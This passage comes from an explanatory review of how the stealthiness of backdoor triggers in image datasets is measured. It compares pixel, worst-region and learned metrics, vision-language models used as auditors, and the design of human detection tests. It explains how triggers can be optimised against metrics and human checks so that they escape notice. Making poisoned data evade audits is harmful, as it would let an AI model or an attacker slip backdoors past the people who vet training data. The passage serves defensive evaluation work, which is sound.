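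Software might still detect an attack that has a low score. The paper's plots show the BadNets images forming a separate cluster in the network's features, and Tajalli and colleagues also found a large trace there. A detector that looks for clusters could find the patch even if it has the best mutual-information score. The two studies disagree about how hard BadNets is to detect inside a model, but neither found that a fainter trigger is reliably harder to detect there.

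An auditor may find simpler clues in the data. In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) studied recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness at each pixel instead of ordinary pictures. Their triggers scored as highly stealthy on standard metrics such as PSNR and SSIM, so they proposed checking for tampering by counting the recorded events and measuring how unevenly those events are distributed. An auditor can count events without the original recording, which PSNR and SSIM require.

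### Vision-language models as auditors

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in text, so an auditor can ask it whether a picture looks tampered with. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, tried this with five commercial models in a study of face recognition. They used 100 pictures from each of the PubFig (celebrities), LFW (faces of public figures) and CIFAR-10 datasets. Between 10% and 17% of the pictures were poisoned.

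The researchers prompted each model to look for signs of a backdoor trigger, with examples including stickers, unnatural make-up, glasses that seemed digitally inserted, and grain. They read each answer and recorded it as "clean" or "poisoned". They also took a majority vote, which flagged a picture if at least three of the five models did.

In the paper's results table, "clean" is the positive answer, so "false positives" are clean pictures that a model flagged. The next table gives these error rates.

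| Model | Clean PubFig pictures flagged | Clean LFW pictures flagged | Clean CIFAR-10 pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.8% | 7.2% | 0% |
| ChatGPT (o4-mini-high) | 1.1% | 0% | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Majority vote | 5.6% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The models found most of the poisoned pictures. Gemini, both ChatGPT models and the majority vote found all of them. In PubFig, Grok missed 20% and Claude missed 30%. Claude also called all 100 pictures from CIFAR-10 clean, which still gave it an accuracy of 90% because only 10 were poisoned. In a dataset with 0.3% poison, a model that always answered "clean" would be 99.7% accurate.

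Celebrities often wear make-up in photographs, which may explain some of the false alarms on PubFig. The prompt listed lipstick, blush and eyeshadow as possible triggers, and a model has no original photograph to compare, so it can't easily tell whether the make-up was added later.

The 100% detection accuracy in the paper's abstract is the majority vote's accuracy on poisoned images. The majority vote also flagged 8 of the 263 clean images, or 3%. At the same rates, in a dataset of 50,000 images with 150 poisoned, it would flag all 150 along with about 1,500 clean images. About one in 11 flagged images would then be poisoned, compared with one in 23 for a person looking for a patch and one in 95 for a person looking for WaNet's warp.

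A person could review 1,650 flagged images, so such a filter would be useful if these rates held. But the study included only 37 poisoned images, and a filter with a true hit rate of about 90% could still catch all of them. GPT-4.1 raised no false alarms on 173 clean faces, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, which would mean around 1,000 false alarms in the larger dataset. Checking that dataset with all five models would take 250,000 queries, and the researchers mention delays, usage limits and privacy as practical obstacles.

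It is also unclear how faint the triggers were. Wahida and colleagues used two attacks, one that adds make-up to faces and one designed to hide a patch in the training images. But they describe the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures as "patched" birds, so the models may have been shown a visible patch. The study didn't test triggers that warp an image, reduce its colour depth or change its frequency components.

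The prompt also described every picture as a facial image, apparently even the birds and aeroplanes of CIFAR-10, which may have affected the answers. It left out the label, so the models could not catch a picture whose only obvious fault was a wrong label.

Wang and colleagues' attack uses a vision-language model to reject poisoned pictures in which the added object is missing or looks out of place. An auditor who asks a similar model to look for out-of-place objects would therefore be checking pictures that have already passed much the same test.

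## Can visibility be measured better?

Averaging lets a picture with a plainly visible patch score almost as well as an untouched one. Researchers can fix this fairly easily by dividing the picture into regions, scoring each one, and reporting the lowest score along with the average.

### Scoring the worst region

Li and colleagues did this with regions of 28×28 pixels in their 2023 work on video backdoors. Two tables in their paper swap the labels of Blend and SIG, so those triggers share a row here.

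| Trigger | Average SSIM | SSIM, worst region | PSNR, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 0.991 | 0.982 | 47.4 dB |
| Their own trigger | 0.983 | 0.972 | 41.6 dB |
| WaNet | 0.933 | 0.842 | 34.3 dB |
| Blend and SIG | 0.715 and 0.726 | 0.515 and 0.435 | 28.7 and 20.2 dB |
| BadNets (white square) | 0.987 | 0.173 | 36.3 dB |

The white square ranks second to FTrojan by average SSIM but last by its worst region. The worst-region ranking fits the traffic-sign tests better, since people in those tests spotted patches, Blend and SIG easily and WaNet much less often. Li and colleagues did not show their own videos to viewers, so this is only an indirect check.

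The worst-region PSNR still gives the square a higher score than the warp, but the square's 36.3 dB is hard to believe. The square measures 21×21 pixels and fills 56% of its region, so on a mid-grey background it would score about 9 dB. At 36.3 dB, pixel values in the region would typically change by only 4 steps out of 255.

The order of averaging and picking the worst region also matters. Li and colleagues averaged each region over the whole test set and then picked the worst one. This works for a square that always sits in the same corner. If the square appeared in a random one of the 64 regions, every region, including the worst, would average about 0.987. Picking the worst region of each picture first and then averaging would still give 0.173.

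A 28×28 region covers three-quarters of a CIFAR-10 picture, so reporting the lowest single SSIM window would be better for small pictures. Regions should also overlap, or a patch on a boundary could be split between four of them.

The worst region's score can also exaggerate a change. Random noise of 4 steps up or down gives an SSIM of about 0.79 in a perfectly flat area, lower than WaNet's 0.842. Yet most people in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues missed noise of about that size.

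### Training a metric on people's ratings

An average gives every region equal weight, while a worst-region score ignores all regions but one. A model trained on human ratings can learn a weighting in between. Liu and colleagues trained such a model, A2SM, on ratings they collected for 10,586 pairs of original and altered photographs.

A2SM runs both pictures through two existing neural networks. One picks up local detail such as texture, and the other relates distant parts of the picture to each other. A2SM then corrects for small misalignments and subtracts one picture's features from the other's to get a map of differences.

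Two further steps adjust this map. The first compares the differences with each other, so that strongly changed regions can count for more. The second uses the original picture to find the regions that matter most to its content, because people mind damage to a face more than damage to the wall behind it. A2SM then predicts a score sᵢ and a weight wᵢ for each region i, and combines them:

score = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

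Suppose 99 regions score 0.95 and one scores 0.1. With equal weights, the average is 0.94. If the low-scoring region has 20 times the weight of any other, the average is 0.81.

On photographs that Liu and colleagues had kept out of training, A2SM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.978 with people's ratings, compared with 0.885 for PSNR. Most of that lead comes from training on ratings of this kind. An older model called AHIQ reached only 0.457 with its existing weights but 0.972 after retraining on the ratings used to train A2SM. A2SM without its two weighting steps still reached 0.970.

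Liu and colleagues tested A2SM on new photographs, but with the same twelve attacks used in its training data. When they trained it on other collections of rated pictures instead, its correlation on the adversarial pictures fell.

| Ratings used to train A2SM | Rank correlation on adversarial pictures |
|---|---|
| The adversarial pictures themselves | 0.978 |
| TID2013 | 0.875 |
| CSIQ | 0.825 |
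| LIVE | 0.770 |
| PIPAL | 0.767 |

All four other versions did worse than plain PSNR. PIPAL has 40 kinds of distortion, so variety alone did not prepare the model for a new kind of change. A2SM would have a similar problem with backdoor triggers, because its training pictures contain no Hello Kitty overlays or WaNet warps.

It might also miss a corner patch. Liu and colleagues score a picture by averaging the results for 15 random crops of 224×224 pixels, apparently taken from the full 512×512 picture. There is only about an 8% chance that any of those crops would include even part of a 21×21 patch in the corner.

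A version for triggers would need new ratings of patches, warps and overlays. It should also drop the amplified difference maps that Liu and colleagues used to rate the faintest changes, since no guard or data auditor has them.

### Newer distances and scores that need no original

DISTS, a 2020 metric, compares the structure and texture of two pictures using a neural network's responses. For ordinary image damage, Liu and colleagues list its rank correlation with ratings as 0.830 on TID2013, where LPIPS has 0.670, and 0.674 on PIPAL, where LPIPS has 0.843. They give no result for DISTS on their adversarial pictures.

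DreamSim (2023) is based on people's judgments of which of two pictures is more like a third in layout, pose and content. Differences in those features are far larger than a faint trigger, so a good DreamSim score would be weak evidence that nobody can see the trigger.

Small changes can also cause errors in metrics that normally match human judgments well. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes imperceptible perturbations that shift the scores of both traditional and learned metrics.

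All these distances need the original picture. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters. They applied ten backdoor attacks and ten attacks on already trained models to six datasets, computed 24 metrics, and collected 30,369 answers, mainly from computer science students. Because the metrics and the answers cover the same attacks, their results don't depend on combining numbers from separate papers.

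One group saw each altered picture beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group saw three clean examples from the same dataset, then judged single pictures as benign or suspicious. A third group judged single pictures without examples. The table shows the absolute value of the rank correlation between each metric and the share of people who noticed an attack.

| Metric | Original beside it | Three clean examples | No clean pictures |
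|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Every metric did worse when people had no original to compare against. An Instagram filter shows why. People noticed it 98.6% of the time beside the original but only 33% to 39% of the time without the original, because a filtered photograph looks like an ordinary photograph.

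No-reference quality models seem a better match for this situation because they rate a single picture. But they rate its quality rather than the visibility of a trigger. A sharp photograph of a dog beside an added red flower may score well, and a blurred photograph with no trigger may score poorly. It is therefore more useful to compare the scores of many clean and many triggered pictures from the same dataset and see how much the two groups overlap.

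These models can also have backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of such models so that a trigger would raise or lower the predicted quality by a chosen amount. In one example, the model scored a clean picture at 67.5, close to the human rating of 68.7. A trigger with a PSNR of about 36 dB lowered the score to 30.0 or raised it to 105.7. An auditor who downloads a quality model would have to trust whoever trained it.

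### Optimising a trigger against a metric

A metric can match people's judgments of existing triggers and still be poor evidence about a trigger made to score well on it. Every metric makes errors, and a search for the best score favours triggers that the metric rates as less visible than they are.

Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.6 with visibility, and both follow a bell curve. An attacker generates 1,000 triggers and keeps the one with the best score. On average, that score will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the mean, but the trigger's visibility will be only about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean (0.6 × 3.2), because the rest of the apparent improvement is error.

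Attackers who optimise a trigger step by step can make the metric even less useful, because they can reach kinds of picture it has never been tested on. Liu and colleagues tried this on A2SM. They took pictures with FGSM noise at five strengths and changed them again by at most 1.3 steps out of 255, in whatever direction raised the score. The noise was still visible, but the average gain in score ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest gain was 0.30. A gain of 0.20 is a whole category on their rating scale, such as from "annoying" to "slightly annoying".

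They therefore recommend using A2SM only to judge finished images and using simpler metrics to make them. Simple metrics have the same weakness in principle. For example, IU's PSNR settles close to whatever minimum its designers set.

A held-out metric, one not used to make or choose the trigger, restores some of the lost evidence. INACTIVE's results on FSIM and FID are an example. But the held-out metric has to make different errors from the metrics that were used. PSNR is no check on a trigger optimised for L2, because the two always rank images of the same size identically. Even a different formula may not be enough, since *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* includes an attack designed to transfer from one metric to others.

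People can serve as the held-out measure if the researchers fix the trigger before the test. Otherwise the researchers may optimise the trigger against the participants. If a visible trigger has a 5% chance of passing and a team independently tests ten such triggers, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should therefore report every version it tested on people.

### Designing a human test

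In the simplest sound design, each trial shows one triggered and one clean picture, and the participant must choose the triggered one. A computer randomises the order of the trials and which picture is on the left. Because the choice is forced, the results depend much less on how readily each person calls pictures suspicious.

*Hide and Seek* shows how misleading that readiness can be. The table gives results for its two groups who judged single pictures.

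| Result | Three clean examples | No clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures flagged | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean pictures flagged | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| d′ | 1.46 | 1.18 |

People without examples had a higher detection rate, but they were also more suspicious and flagged almost twice as many clean pictures. Their d′ was lower, meaning they were slightly worse at telling the pictures apart, so the higher detection rate doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that people without examples are not easier to fool.

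Half of the trials should pair a triggered picture with its own original, to test whether anyone can see the change at all. The other half should pair a triggered picture with a clean picture of a different scene, which is closer to an auditor's task. One scene may look odd for reasons unrelated to the trigger, so the trigger should be on scene A for half of the participants and on scene B for the rest. The study should report results for the two kinds of trial separately.

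Forced-choice tests measure what people can see when they know something is there. To estimate what an unsuspecting guard would notice, researchers also need to test people who judge single pictures and have not learned what the trigger looks like.

The difference can be large. Nguyen and Tran's trained participants had a d′ of 1.23 for WaNet. In *Hide and Seek*, where participants apparently received no lesson on each attack, people with clean examples flagged 17.8% of warped pictures, for a d′ of about 0.2. That figure is rough because the false-alarm rate covers all attacks and datasets together. The two studies also used different pictures.

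**Viewing size.** The pictures should appear as large as they would to the relevant auditor or guard, and the paper should give their physical size, the viewing distance and the method of enlargement. Liu and colleagues come close to this by showing 512×512-pixel pictures at their original resolution on identical 27-inch monitors, under measured lighting, at a viewing distance of about four times the picture's height. *Hide and Seek* showed small pictures at four times their original width and height.

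Some trials should be controls, with a trigger that anyone can see, such as a white square. *Hide and Seek* found a serious problem through a similar check. It first used Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 200 questionnaires at $0.50 each and workers whose approval rates exceeded 95%. Each questionnaire included two identical pairs and two completely different pairs. The workers called about half of each kind different, so they were evidently answering at random.

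The researchers should decide in advance how many control trials a participant may fail before they exclude that person, and they should leave the controls out of the main result.

**Sample size.** Suppose a team decides before the test that a d′ below 0.2 is negligible. In a choice between two pictures, a d′ of 0.2 corresponds to 55.62% correct answers, against 50% for guessing. If people really are guessing, the team wants a 90% chance of ruling out a d′ of 0.2 or more with 95% confidence. It needs this many independent answers:

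n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.0562² ≈ 678

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the 95th and 90th percentiles of the standard normal distribution, 0.25 is the variance of a single guess, and 0.0562 is the gap between 55.62% and 50%.

Answers about the same pair of pictures may be similar, so the team needs more than 678 answers. If 20 people judge each pair and the similarity ρ is 0.1, the team needs 678 × (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1,970. Twenty people who each judge the same 100 pairs would provide 2,000. Each condition needs this many, so testing both with and without originals takes twice as many.

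Adding people can't make up for too few pictures. The WaNet test used 25 triggered pictures. If ρ were 0.1, the answers would carry no more information than 25 / 0.1 = 250 independent answers, however many people took part.

For a choice between two pictures, d′ is √2 × z(share correct). If 1,010 of the 2,000 answers were correct, d′ would be 0.02, with a 90% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.13. The upper end of this interval, which is the one-sided 95% limit the team chose, is below 0.2, so the trigger would pass. The team should calculate the final interval by repeatedly resampling both people and pictures, because the true ρ may not be 0.1.

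Researchers should report results for each person and each picture as well as the average. Someone who guesses on 100 pairs will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a participant who gets 75 right can probably see the trigger.

### What a paper should report

Tajalli and colleagues end their October 2026 study with a reporting template. It covers the threat model, the poisoning rate, the model's accuracy on clean pictures and the attack success rate, followed by evidence from three places.

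- For the image, a paper should give both a pixel-level and a perceptual score where possible.
- For the model's features, it should give a measure of how far clean and poisoned pictures separate overall, plus one that compares them class by class if the poisoned pictures split into groups.
- For the model's parameters, it should report how strongly channels respond to the trigger and how much they influence the output, if the researchers have access to the model's internals.

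They also say that a paper should report the trigger's settings, the image resolution, and whether the scores come from training or test triggers. Researchers who claim a trigger is stealthy should also specify which kind of evidence they mean. A researcher who claims only that people cannot see a trigger would need just the image evidence.

Human results give some support to the advice to use two kinds of image score, since a pixel-level score can separate a patch from a warp when SSIM and LPIPS barely do. But PSNR and LPIPS would satisfy the template, and in *Hide and Seek* their correlations with detection were only 0.48 and 0.59 when people had no clean pictures. Both scores need the original image, so combining them cannot fill the gap in predicting what people detect without it.

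The template should include resolution. In *Hide and Seek*, the metrics showed much the same pattern on all six datasets, but people's answers differed between datasets. Participants found small patches harder to notice in the larger ImageNet pictures, and noise harder to notice in complex scenes. They easily flagged most attacks on synthetic digits with clean backgrounds.

There is equally good reason to score training and test triggers separately, since an auditor sees the training triggers and a guard sees the test triggers. The success rate should be measured on the same test trigger as the visibility score. Otherwise, a paper could report the visibility of a faint version alongside the success rate of a more visible one.

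Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that image metrics are imperfect proxies for human perception and that attackers can game any fixed benchmark. But their template has no entry for a human test or for which scores the researchers used to make or select the trigger. Without the second entry, a reader can't tell whether a score was held out or the attack was designed to do well on it.
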